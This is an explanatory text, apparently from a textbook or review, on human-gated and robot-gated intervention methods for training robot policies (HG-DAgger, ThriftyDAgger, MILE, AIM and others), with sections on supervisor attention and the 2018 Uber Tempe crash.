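Limits on the robot's speed, force and reach let the supervisor concentrate on slower mistakes, such as a parcel slipping from the gripper or a fold going wrong. By taking over, the supervisor tries to save the order and give the policy an example of the correct action. Both depend on noticing the mistake in time, which becomes harder as the policy improves and mistakes become rare.

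### The human-gated loop

The best-known method for this is HG-DAgger, a human-gated version of the DAgger loop. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, developed it for a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. It starts from demonstrations and retrains after each batch of attempts, as DAgger does. Each attempt goes as follows:

1. The policy runs while the supervisor watches.
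2. When the supervisor judges that the robot has entered an unsafe state, they take control.
3. The supervisor steers the robot back to a safe, stable state, with sole control throughout.
4. The system stores what the robot sensed and what the supervisor did at each step of the recovery.
5. The supervisor hands control back, and the policy carries on.

In the driving experiments, the first policy learned from 10,000 recorded steps. Five further rounds each added about 2,000 steps, except the last, which added fewer because the policy by then seldom needed a person to take over.

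Let $g(x)$ be 1 when the supervisor considers the state $x$ unsafe and 0 otherwise. The action that reaches the motors is

$$a = g(x)\,\pi_H(x) + (1-g(x))\,\pi_N(o),$$

where $\pi_H$ is the human, $\pi_N$ is the policy and $o$ is what the policy observes. The human may know things about $x$ that are missing from $o$. For example, a supervisor standing beside an arm might hear a motor straining and back off. If the policy has no microphone or force sensor, the recording teaches it to retreat for no reason it can detect.

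Step 3 is the main change from the original loop. Some versions of DAgger choose at random, at every time step, whether the human or the policy acts. When a person steers this way, the wheel responds only some of the time. This feels like a delay, and people tend to overcorrect when controls lag. In simulation, DAgger's results became erratic in later rounds, as the human's share of control shrank, while HG-DAgger improved faster and more steadily. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay made the human's corrections worse.

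Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. Over the first 5,000 recorded steps, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the behavior cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times. They acknowledge that these counts are too small to support firm conclusions. A separate safety driver monitored the car at all times, in addition to the person supplying corrections. They warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable wherever the human cannot quickly spot and react to danger.

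Takeovers can also show how much uncertainty a supervisor tolerates. HG-DAgger trains several networks for the same job and records how much their outputs disagree at each takeover. It then uses the average over the most recent quarter of takeovers as a threshold. In simulation, the policy had about one-twelfth as many collisions per metre when it started from states below the threshold as when it started from states above it. But if a supervisor habitually reacts late, HG-DAgger will record the disagreement at a later and probably worse moment, and may set the threshold too high.

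### Controls, cameras and handing back

In Kelly and colleagues' car, the human took over by turning the steering wheel and handed back control by pressing a button. This design is worth copying because a person should be able to take over without looking for a switch, and should hand back control only on purpose.

Robot arms have less obvious controls. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) used a SpaceMouse, a small puck that the supervisor pushes in the direction the gripper should move. In their simulated tasks, the supervisor could move the gripper along three axes and open or close it, but not rotate it. This restriction was meant to help people step in more quickly and consistently, but it left them unable to fix mistakes that require rotation. For a two-armed robot, the team used a second pair of arms that copied the robot's pose while the policy was working, so the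 supervisor could grasp arms that were already in the right position. Without this matching, the robot could lurch at takeover.

A person on site can see depth, hear a collision and clear a jam, but has to stay out of the arm's reach. A remote supervisor is out of danger and can serve several sites, but sees only what the cameras show, and someone on site still has to pick up dropped items.

In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to hand control back to the policy. Handing back too early leaves the policy close to the state in which it just failed, while waiting too long means the supervisor finishes the job by teleoperation and records ordinary demonstrations. A sensible compromise is to hand back once the object is secure and the arm is in a pose that occurs often in the training data. The policy should then plan again, because any actions left over from the sequence it planned before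 the takeover (32 actions long in one of Teegavarapu and colleagues' experiments) no longer fit the scene.

### When people step in, and how well they correct

Teegavarapu and colleagues asked eight people who were familiar with teleoperation to supervise a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, with the human in control for roughly 40,000. To judge the takeovers, the researchers separately trained a reliable policy for each task, together with a function $V^*$ that scores how close any state is to success. They then measured recent progress as

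$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}),$$

the change in the score over the last $k$ steps.

People tended to take over after this score had levelled off or fallen. The quality of the robot's action at a single moment was nearly the same whether or not they intervened, so they were apparently responding to a trend. The researchers used this to build a model that predicts takeovers. The best-fitting version predicts one when the score has dropped by a set amount over nine steps, by which point the robot is already doing worse than before. On data it had not seen, the model caught 61% of the interventions, but people had intervened in only about one in six of the cases it flagged, compared with one in 12 for random guessing at the right overall rate.

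According to the study's description, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were instructed to do so, the study's design partly produced its main finding. Even so, a supervisor who waits for progress to stall offers poor protection against a sudden swing of the robot's arm, which may happen while the task is going well.

The human corrections were only slightly better than the robot's actions. Depending on the participant, the human action scored higher than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, compared with 50% expected by chance. A typical action during an intervention implied about 3.2 times as many steps to the goal as the best available action, compared with 1.9 times in ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of interventions, the robot ended further from success than it started.

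These figures probably understate how useful people are. The learned scoring function reflects one way of doing the task, so a person who grasps an object from the other side can score badly for a good plan. The participants also had limited controls and no real object in front of them. But the result weakens an assumption in HG-DAgger, which trains the policy to copy whatever the supervisor does. When four participants supervised six learning methods, HG-DAgger learned something but fell well short of Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method, which treats corrections as hints about what to try. In simulations with flawless corrections, HG-DAgger was competitive. It is worth training supervisors and giving them good controls before collecting thousands of their corrections.

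### Learning from the times nobody steps in

A supervisor also provides information by leaving the robot alone. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık propose a method that learns both from interventions and from decisions not to intervene. USC RASC, the robotics centre at the University of Southern California, explains the idea with a robot moving quickly towards a glass of water. Most people would step in because they expect the robot to knock the glass over, but they are less likely to do so if the glass is empty.

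MILE expresses this as a probability. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the supervisor's mental model of the robot, meaning what they expect it to do. If the supervisor would choose action $a$, the chance that they intervene is

$$\Phi\big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[Q(s,a')] - c\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $c$ is the effort of intervening. Suppose $c = 1$ and the supervisor's action is worth 3 more than what they expect from the robot. The chance is then $\Phi(2)$, or about 98%. If they trust the robot more and expect a difference of only 0.5, it falls to $\Phi(-0.5)$, or about 31%. The robot may be making exactly the same mistake in both cases.

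One network learns the policy and another learns the supervisor's mental model. Training rewards them for predicting when the person intervened, and rewards the policy for matching what the person then did. Periods without intervention therefore also affect the policy, as weak evidence that its actions were acceptable.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a real arm that had to push an octagonal block through a matching hole. The initial policy could not do the task. After four rounds with three supervised attempts each, it succeeded 80% of the time, while the other imitation methods barely improved. MILE also matched or beat competing methods in four simulated tasks, but there the simulated supervisor intervened according to MILE's own formula, which gave it an advantage. A study with 10 people is better evidence for the formula, which predicted their interventions more accurately than a plain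 neural network or always guessing that nobody would step in.

MILE uses only the current state, although Teegavarapu and colleagues found that recent history matters. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge this limitation, since people often wait to see whether a robot will recover. The method also assumes an attentive supervisor with an accurate idea of the robot, which is a more serious problem for paid work. If the supervisor is reading a message while the robot crushes a box, MILE counts the lack of intervention as mild approval.

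### What long watching does to attention

People are bad at watching for rare events. The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated this in the 1940s, in work prompted by wartime radar operators who missed signals. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second, for two hours. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened about 12 times every half hour. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and a quarter or more in each later half hour.

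Supervising a robot is more varied than Mackworth's task, and a poor policy keeps its supervisor busy. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's study, people were in control 30% to 40% of the time, which left them little time to get bored. Supervising a policy that needs help once an hour is much more like Mackworth's task, so the risk of inattention grows as the robot gets better.

After noticing a problem, a person still needs time to take over. In a driving simulator, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take back control from an automated car at 70 mph, with no emergency. Drivers who had only been watching the road took about 2 to 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds. The median rose to about 6 seconds when they had been reading. The drivers were free to take their time, so people can react faster than this. But they were prompted to take over, while a human-gated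 supervisor has to notice the problem without a prompt.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A developmental driving system controlled the car, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out the sequence:

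| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for 1 second | Receives no alert |
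| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown | Hears the alarm |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The system had never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her previous movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

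The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down at the bottom of the centre console. She had a clear view of the pedestrian for at least 5.6 seconds before impact. In a later test at the site, a police officer at the wheel could see a colleague standing at the roadside from 637 feet away, a distance the car would cover in nearly 10 seconds at 45 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

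The NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed to the crash. The company had not properly assessed the risks of its tests, supervised its operators poorly and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, partly so it could run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but managers seldom looked at the recordings. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash.

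On paper, she was well prepared to supervise the car. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which included practice with jaywalking pedestrians, and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had rewarded her for good performance a few months earlier. The fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times. That experience may have made her less likely to expect anything different on the next lap.

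A slow robot arm in a closed cell can do far less harm than a car in traffic, and it can stop whenever a situation is unclear, which a car cannot always do safely. The mistake in Uber's design could still occur in a warehouse. Uber's engineers held back the car's braking because they worried about false alarms, and they relied on the operator to respond to real hazards. But the company did not reliably check that she was watching.

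Robotaxi companies still use people in this role. When Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat of each car to monitor it, and Tesla reported several crashes to federal regulators in the first months. A monitor on board therefore does not prevent every crash. Crash reports alone are not enough to work out how many crashes the monitors did prevent. That would also require a record of each intervention and a good estimate of what the car would have done without it.

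### Keeping the supervisor alert

Shorter periods of watching have the best experimental support. When Mackworth's volunteers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance no longer declined. Uber required a break only after four and a half hours of driving. But a stricter rule would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash, which happened 39 minutes into the trip. The operator was distracted from the start, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor.

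Attention checks address distraction more directly, if someone acts on the results. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's occasional video reviews caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, and the company dismissed half of them. In the last three minutes before the crash, the Tempe operator looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least 3 seconds. An alarm that sounded after 3 seconds could have alerted her several times before the pedestrian appeared. Uber introduced real-time attention monitoring after the crash, which the NTSB welcomed as a start, but no one has measured how much it helped. Eye tracking can also miss someone who is looking at the screen but thinking about something else. For robots, a company can add harmless tests, such as making an arm drift slowly off course in a closed cell and timing the operator's response.

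The argument for fewer robots per person is mostly arithmetic. A supervisor who looks at four screens in turn for 5 seconds each leaves every robot unwatched for 15 seconds at a time, long enough for a bad grasp to cause a spill. The NTSB found that removing the second operator increased the demands on the remaining one and took away a layer of protection, and Uber returned to two people per car after the crash. Neither fact establishes how many robot arms one person can watch in a warehouse. The calculation is different when robots ask for help, as in the three-robot user study by Hoque and colleagues.

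Alarms help only if they leave enough time. Uber's alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own warning and emergency braking system, but Uber's software switched it off in autonomous mode. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver had not responded, the braking would have avoided the collision in 17 cases and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo sells the system, but the result supports the idea, which also makes sense for robots, that the machine should slow or stop first and call the supervisor while doing so.

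### Signs that monitoring is failing

The rate of spoiled orders is a poor guide to whether supervisors are paying attention. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that would fail without help and $d$ the share of those failures that the supervisor catches and repairs. The failure rate with help is then

$$f = p(1-d).$$

With $p = 10\%$ and $d = 90\%$, one attempt in 100 fails. Suppose a better policy cuts $p$ to 2%, and the supervisor, with less to do, now catches only half of the failures. The failure rate, which is the company's main figure, is still 1%, but the supervisor is now a much weaker safeguard. If the robot then has to handle an unfamiliar product and $p$ returns to 10%, the failure rate will rise to 5% unless the supervisor becomes more attentive.

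Companies therefore need to track the supervisor separately. Several patterns in the logs should prompt a closer look, though each can have an innocent explanation:

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|
| The delay between the first visible error and the takeover grows | The new policy's errors are harder to see |
| More failed attempts contain no intervention | The failures now happen too fast to catch |
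| Interventions drop late in a shift, but failures do not | A different mix of products arrives at that time |
| The supervisor misses planted tests | The camera did not show the test clearly |
| The supervisor hands back and retakes control within seconds | The policy cannot yet cope with that state |

The delay is the most useful of these, because it can grow while the supervisor is still rescuing every order. To measure it, someone must review a sample of recordings and mark when each error first became visible, including errors the supervisor missed. If the delay has grown, the company should shorten the watching periods or assign fewer robots to each person. It should also keep the unreviewed recordings from those shifts out of any training that treats a lack of intervention as approval.

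## The robot asks for help when a state is new or risky

In a robot-gated method, the robot decides when to request an intervention, so the supervisor can do other work instead of watching for hours for rare mistakes. Software computes a score at every step, and when the score passes a threshold, the robot stops and sends a request. Nobody is watching if a grasp fails while the score is low, and frequent requests in harmless states leave the supervisor little time for other work.

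The robot also has to be able to wait for help. An arm can usually hold a parcel still until someone answers, but it cannot stop and wait halfway through pouring a drink.

### Predicting disagreement with the supervisor

An early version of this idea is SafeDAgger. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a second network to predict whether the policy was about to act differently from the supervisor. With $\pi_N$ for the policy, $\pi_H$ for the supervisor and $o$ for the camera image, the network learns to flag images where

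$$\|\pi_N(o) - \pi_H(o)\|^2 > \tau.$$

The network needs examples of the supervisor's actions to learn this, but once trained, it predicts from the image alone. The supervisor therefore only has to act when called.

Zhang and Cho tested the method in a car-racing simulator, where the supervisor was a program that had access to the exact position of every car. Steering commands ranged from −1 to 1. Zhang and Cho set $\tau$ to 0.0025, so any difference above 0.05 counted as unsafe. They chose this value because it marked roughly 20% of the first training examples as unsafe.

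A policy trained only on demonstrations drove badly on its own. When the second network could hand control to the supervisor, the same policy completed its test laps without leaving the track, and the supervisor drove for 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of training on the flagged images, the policy could drive the laps by itself. A policy trained with ordinary DAgger on the same number of randomly picked examples improved more slowly.

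These results depend on a supervisor that takes over instantly. Zhang and Cho also trained the network to predict disagreement one second ahead and saw a similar trend, which they took as a sign that the method could work in practice. But even the fastest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study needed more than one second to take over. The second network also gets its input from the policy's internal activations, so it may miss an obstacle that the policy's visual layers fail to register.

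### Disagreement among several policies

A single limit on disagreement treats all states alike. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) object in *EnsembleDAgger* that a steering error harmless on an open road can be disastrous next to a wall. Any fixed $\tau$ will therefore be too strict on the open road or too loose near the wall.

EnsembleDAgger adds a measure of novelty, meaning how far the current state lies from the states in the training data. Like HG-DAgger, it compares the outputs of several networks trained for the same job. These outputs are roughly the same where training data are plentiful, but they tend to differ elsewhere because the data don't constrain them to match.

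Suppose five networks each predict how far to move a gripper to the left. In a familiar state, they might output 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 cm, with a variance of 0.004. In an unfamiliar state, they might output −1.0, −0.5, 0.5, 2.0 and 3.0 cm, with a variance of 2.26. The averages are similar (1.0 and 0.8 cm), so a single network's output would not reveal the difference.

EnsembleDAgger lets the policy act only if this variance is below one threshold and the average action is close enough to the supervisor's. Menda and colleagues compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum, setting each to let the policy act in the same share of states. The variance condition let the policy act near states it had already seen, while the closeness condition let it act in states scattered across the whole range. This happened because an untrained network sometimes matches the right action by luck,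 even in dangerous states. On a simulated running robot, the variance condition also produced better policies for the same loss of performance during training.

*CubeDAgger* (2025) states in its summary of the method that using both conditions requires the expert to supply an action at every time step. A program can do that in a simulator, but a person who had to do it would save no work by having the robot call for help. Later methods therefore kept the variance and dropped the comparison with the expert's action at every step. The compute an ensemble needs also grows in proportion to its size. Running five copies is practical for a small network but takes a lot of compute for a vision-language-action model.

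Menda and colleagues acknowledge two further gaps. They offer no way to choose the thresholds, which HG-DAgger later set using the supervisor's takeovers. They also assume that familiar states are safe, which is false where the expert has to pass close to danger to complete the task.

### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

SafeDAgger uses the same prediction to start and to end an intervention. If the prediction hovers around the threshold, control can pass back and forth every few steps, too quickly for the supervisor to fix anything. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) changes the rule for handing back control in two ways.

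While a person is in control, LazyDAgger measures the difference between the person's action and the policy's instead of predicting it. It also sets a lower threshold for handing control back to the robot than for calling the person, much as a thermostat turns the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C. During training, it adds random noise to the person's actions so that the recordings cover more of the surrounding states. This makes sense in a simulator but is harder to recommend for a real arm handling fragile objects, such as a customer's glassware.

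In three simulated walking and running tasks, LazyDAgger reduced the number of switches between policy and supervisor by 46% to 79% compared with SafeDAgger. A real two-armed robot then had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, using each method's rules for calling the supervisor and handing back control, without further training. The policy succeeded in none of 10 attempts alone, two with SafeDAgger's rules and eight with LazyDAgger's. With SafeDAgger's rules, control tended to return to the policy before the person had got the fabric past the difficult stage, and five attempts reached the move limit.

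The separate thresholds can't have caused that result, because the team set them to the same value for the fabric task. Most of the improvement probably came from measuring disagreement during the intervention instead of predicting it. Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot didn't ask for help when its intended action was badly wrong, which no rule for returning control to the robot can fix.

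Longer interventions also cost something. Over the 10 fabric attempts, the person made 43 moves with LazyDAgger's rule and 34 with SafeDAgger's, but there were only 21 switches instead of 53. LazyDAgger thus saves the person time if one switch takes longer than

$$\frac{43-34}{53-21} \approx 0.28$$

of a move, which is almost always true. Choosing its thresholds is more troublesome. Hoque and colleagues had to repeat the experiments for each new setting, which uses up the supervisor time that the method is meant to save.

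### Why novelty and disagreement are not enough

Both signals can miss a risky state that is familiar, because they don't measure how precise the action has to be. Suppose every demonstration for a packing robot ends with a box sliding into a tight slot. This step is common in the data, so the networks in an ensemble agree closely and the novelty score is low. But if the slot leaves only a millimetre of clearance, a small error shared by all the networks will jam the box.

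Disagreement is flawed in a different way, because its size doesn't always reflect the risk. If the empty gripper crosses the table 5 cm to the left of the supervisor's usual path, nothing happens, but if it closes 5 mm away from where the supervisor would grasp, the box falls. If the threshold is low enough to catch the bad grasp, the robot will also call the supervisor for the harmless detour.

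### ThriftyDAgger's two signals

Later in 2021, Hoque and colleagues proposed ThriftyDAgger, which combines novelty with an estimate of whether the policy will finish the task. It measures novelty with an ensemble of five policies. It computes the variance across the ensemble for each component of the action, such as movement along one axis or rotation, and averages these variances.

Task risk is the estimated probability that the policy will fail its task from the current state. To estimate it, ThriftyDAgger trains another network to predict success. Let $G(s)$ be 1 if the task is complete in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The network approximates

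$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, G(s_{t'})\right],$$

where the average is over what happens if the policy stays in control. An attempt ends when the task is complete, so at most one term in the sum is nonzero, and $Q$ is the probability of success with a slight reduction for slow success. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.9999$. A certain success 100 steps away therefore scores $0.9999^{100} \approx 0.99$. Task risk is

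$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat Q(s,a),$$

where $\hat Q$ is the network's estimate of $Q$. The network learns by making its estimate at each step consistent with its estimate at the next one, with the value fixed at 1 once the task is complete. If a jammed ring hardly ever leads to completion, the low estimate gradually spreads back to the states that lead to the jam.

The network needs data on what happens when the policy gets no help, so in the simulated ring-threading task the robot made 10 unaided attempts after every 2,000 steps of supervised work. A company would have to make such attempts with test goods or accept some spoiled orders.

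Two rules then decide who is in control:

- The robot requests help if novelty exceeds a threshold $\delta_h$ **or** task risk exceeds a threshold $\beta_h$.
- The robot takes control back if the squared difference between its proposed action and the person's is below $\delta_r$ **and** task risk is below $\beta_r$, which is lower than $\beta_h$.

Novelty alone is enough for the robot to call the supervisor because a trained network estimates the risk, and its estimate deserves little trust in a state unlike its training data. Joining the conditions for taking control back with "and" makes the robot slower to take control back than to give it up, as in LazyDAgger. A low task risk doesn't mean that the robot is safe to stand next to.

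### From a help budget to thresholds

The supervisor sets a help budget $\alpha$, the share of steps at which the robot should request help, instead of choosing thresholds by trial and error. ThriftyDAgger then sets the risk threshold $\beta_h$ to the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile of the risk scores of all states the policy has visited so far, so a share $1-\alpha$ of those scores are at or below it. It sets the novelty threshold $\delta_h$ from the novelty scores in the same way.

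Suppose a robot has visited 20 states, with these invented risk scores in ascending order:

0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.31, 0.46, 0.72

With a budget of 10%, two of the 20 scores should be above the threshold, so $\beta_h$ is the eighteenth score, 0.31. ThriftyDAgger sets $\beta_r$ to the median, here 0.09. The robot calls for help when its risk score rises above 0.31 and does not take back control until the score is below 0.09. The remaining threshold, $\delta_r$, is the average squared difference between the policy's actions and the person's in states where the person was in control.

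The rule uses only the order of the scores. If the network's scores were all half the true risk, the thresholds would also halve and the robot would ask for help at the same moments. This helps because it is easier to train a network to rank states than to produce accurate probabilities. However, a score of 0.31 does not necessarily mean a 31% chance of failure.

A small budget can lead to frequent calls. If steps were independent, a 1% budget would give a 100-step attempt a $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, chance of at least one call. Risky steps tend to cluster, so the true chance would be lower. The budget also applies to each signal separately, so the total rate of calls can exceed it. In the ring task, with a 1% budget, novelty triggered calls at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, for a total of nearly 2%.

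The budget also does not limit how long the person stays in control, so a 1% budget does not mean that the supervisor will spend only 1% of the day helping. In the same experiment, the supervisor made 4,153 of the 10,000 actions during training, or 42%, because the strict rule for handing back control made each intervention long.

A deeper problem is that the threshold depends on how much help is available, not how much the robot needs. If a policy fails half its attempts, a 1% budget limits calls to its worst moments, so many recoverable failures get no help. If the policy hardly ever fails, the same budget still sets the threshold at the top 1% of past scores, however low they are. Setting the threshold by weighing how bad a failure is against how disruptive a call is would avoid this, but it would require scores that can be read as probabilities of failure.

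### Results with one robot

In ring threading, the main simulated test, every method started with the same 30 demonstrations and then trained for 10,000 steps, some taken by the policy and some by a human supervisor. Hoque and colleagues also trained two reduced versions of ThriftyDAgger, each without one of its signals.

| Method | Human actions in the 10,000 steps | Attempts completed during training, with help | Success alone after training |
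|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 1,540 | 48 of 73 | 24 of 100 |
| LazyDAgger | 996 | 37 of 67 | 48 of 100 |
| HG-DAgger | 1,705 | 83 of 83 | 57 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 2,555 | 62 of 80 | 49 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 936 | 72 of 81 | 49 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 4,153 | 76 of 86 | 73 of 100 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy, and removing either the novelty signal or the risk signal cut the policy's success rate without human help to 49%. With help, the full method completed all 20 attempts, the version without the risk signal completed 18, and the version without the novelty signal completed 12. The risk network alone evidently missed states in which the policy needed help.

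Hoque and colleagues conclude that ThriftyDAgger's requests are as informative as the interventions an expert would choose. But the table shows that ThriftyDAgger's policy learned from more than twice as many corrections as HG-DAgger's, so some of its 16-point lead may come from the number of corrections rather than their timing. The number can't explain the whole lead, though, because the version without novelty also received more corrections than HG-DAgger and did worse.

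For a robot doing paid work, the middle column matters as much as the last one. When a person watched and decided when to step in, every attempt during training succeeded. With ThriftyDAgger, 10 of 86 failed, and each of those could have been a customer's order. ThriftyDAgger frees the supervisor from watching the screen, but a company comparing the two approaches should account for these failures.

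ThriftyDAgger's lead over human-gated training also disappeared in a second simulated task, reported in Hoque and colleagues' appendix. The robot had to stack one cube on another, with both in random positions. ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts, compared with 56 for HG-DAgger, 40 for LazyDAgger and 3 for SafeDAgger. ThriftyDAgger succeeded only 8 times when it didn't use novelty to decide when to ask for help, and 31 times when it didn't use risk. It called the supervisor 153 times, compared with 201 interventions under HG-DAgger, but the supervisor again took more actions in total with ThriftyDAgger.

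On the physical cable-routing robot, the two methods used similar amounts of correction, 347 human actions for ThriftyDAgger and 301 for HG-DAgger. Working alone, ThriftyDAgger's policy completed only two more of the 15 attempts than HG-DAgger's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even the 16-point lead in ring threading has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 29 points, which accounts only for random variation in the test attempts. Another supervisor or training run could shift the results further. Together, the three tasks support the claim that both signals help and that ThriftyDAgger beats the earlier robot-gated methods, but they don't show that a robot can decide when it needs help better than an attentive person can.

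### One person and three robots

The case for robot-gated help is stronger when one person oversees several robots. Hoque and colleagues asked 10 people, some with no background in robotics, to supervise three simulated arms threading rings. Each participant tried four methods in random order. With the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a chime signaled a request for help, then helped the robots in the order of their requests. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots on screen and did not play the game.

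Each session lasted 350 steps. With ThriftyDAgger, the three robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks in total, compared with 5.1 for both LazyDAgger and HG-DAgger and 3.0 for SafeDAgger. Participants found 33 matching pairs of cards, compared with 21 under LazyDAgger, the next best. They reported more frustration with HG-DAgger and with SafeDAgger, which kept interrupting them in very similar states.

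The burden formula, $B = C\,(L + I)$, puts the supervisor's side into one number. The study did not measure $L$, the time lost in switching over and back. Assume that it is 5 steps, or about nine seconds at the pace of the sessions. With ThriftyDAgger there were 7.9 interventions and 179.4 human actions per session, so $I = 179.4/7.9 \approx 22.7$ and

$$B = 7.9 \times (5 + 22.7) \approx 219 \text{ steps}.$$

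The same calculation for all four methods gives:

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Burden if $L = 5$ | Tasks completed | Burden per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 345 | 3.0 | 115 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 270 | 5.1 | 53 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198.0 | 251 | 5.1 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 219 | 9.2 | 24 |

SafeDAgger's requests would take up nearly the whole session. If switching took 20 steps, or about 35 seconds, only ThriftyDAgger's requests would fit into 350 steps. The formula also understates the human time HG-DAgger requires, because it counts only the time around interventions, while participants using that method had to watch the entire session.

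Ten people are a small sample, but each tried every method, and a lead of four tasks is large compared with a typical spread of about two. It is less certain that the result carries over to real work, because ring threading was the only task, a session took about 10 minutes, and the simulated robot could wait for help without dropping anything. Even with the best method, the person acted in about half of all steps, so these policies were still far from letting someone do a different job at the same time.

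### Keeping up with an improving policy

A score that correctly identifies when the robot needs help early in training may not do so later. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) argue in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* that methods based on uncertainty adapt poorly as the policy learns. In one of their simulated drives, the car ahead suddenly turned and a human expert would have stepped in, but the ensemble's variance stayed low. In another, the policy could handle a curve, but the variance still triggered a request for help.

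An alternative, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), trains a network to predict when a supervisor would intervene. In states where the supervisor has acted, the network learns to score the supervisor's action −1 and the current policy's action +1 if it differs too much from the supervisor's. As the policy starts to match the supervisor in a state, fewer of its actions there receive the high score, until the robot no longer has a reason to call for help.

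A second part of the training pushes the score at each step toward 0.99 times the score at the next step. If a mistake with a score of +1 is 10 steps ahead, the current score should be about $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$, so the robot can ask for help before the mistake happens. AIM requests help when the score is above the 95% quantile of scores for past states, and it takes control back when its action is close enough to the supervisor's. The supervisor has to watch and decide when to intervene only during the first two attempts.

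Cai and colleagues compared the methods in a driving simulator, giving each 2,000 steps of expert time. AIM's policy then completed 82% of test drives alone, close to the expert's own 84%. ThriftyDAgger reached 58%, EnsembleDAgger 60% and HG-DAgger 61%. The expert controlled 24% of all training steps with AIM and 21% with ThriftyDAgger, so the gain came from more useful help rather than less of it. In a simple grid world where an agent had to navigate several rooms, AIM reached 63% and ThriftyDAgger 42%. AIM did need less help there, with about 400 expert steps instead of 2,000.

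The argument about fixed thresholds applies to EnsembleDAgger, which ran with a constant threshold. It applies less well to ThriftyDAgger, because Cai and colleagues regularly recalculated its quantiles during training, as the original method requires. AIM differs from ThriftyDAgger mainly in its signal. Looking ahead seems to be the valuable part of that signal, since AIM without that second part of the training scored only 57%, about the same as the older methods.

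AIM's signal also returns to SafeDAgger's idea of predicting disagreement with the supervisor. A robot arm that approaches a box from the left, when the supervisor prefers the right, could therefore trigger an unnecessary request for help. This may matter less in driving, where most large differences in steering have consequences. The experiments don't compare AIM with SafeDAgger or LazyDAgger.

The expert in these tests was a trained neural network that responded instantly and almost always chose the right action. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test AIM with human supervisors, who make mistakes. They also did not test it on physical robots. The results are good evidence that a robot should decide when to ask for help based on what its current policy is about to do, but they don't yet give a company with robot arms a reason to prefer AIM to ThriftyDAgger.

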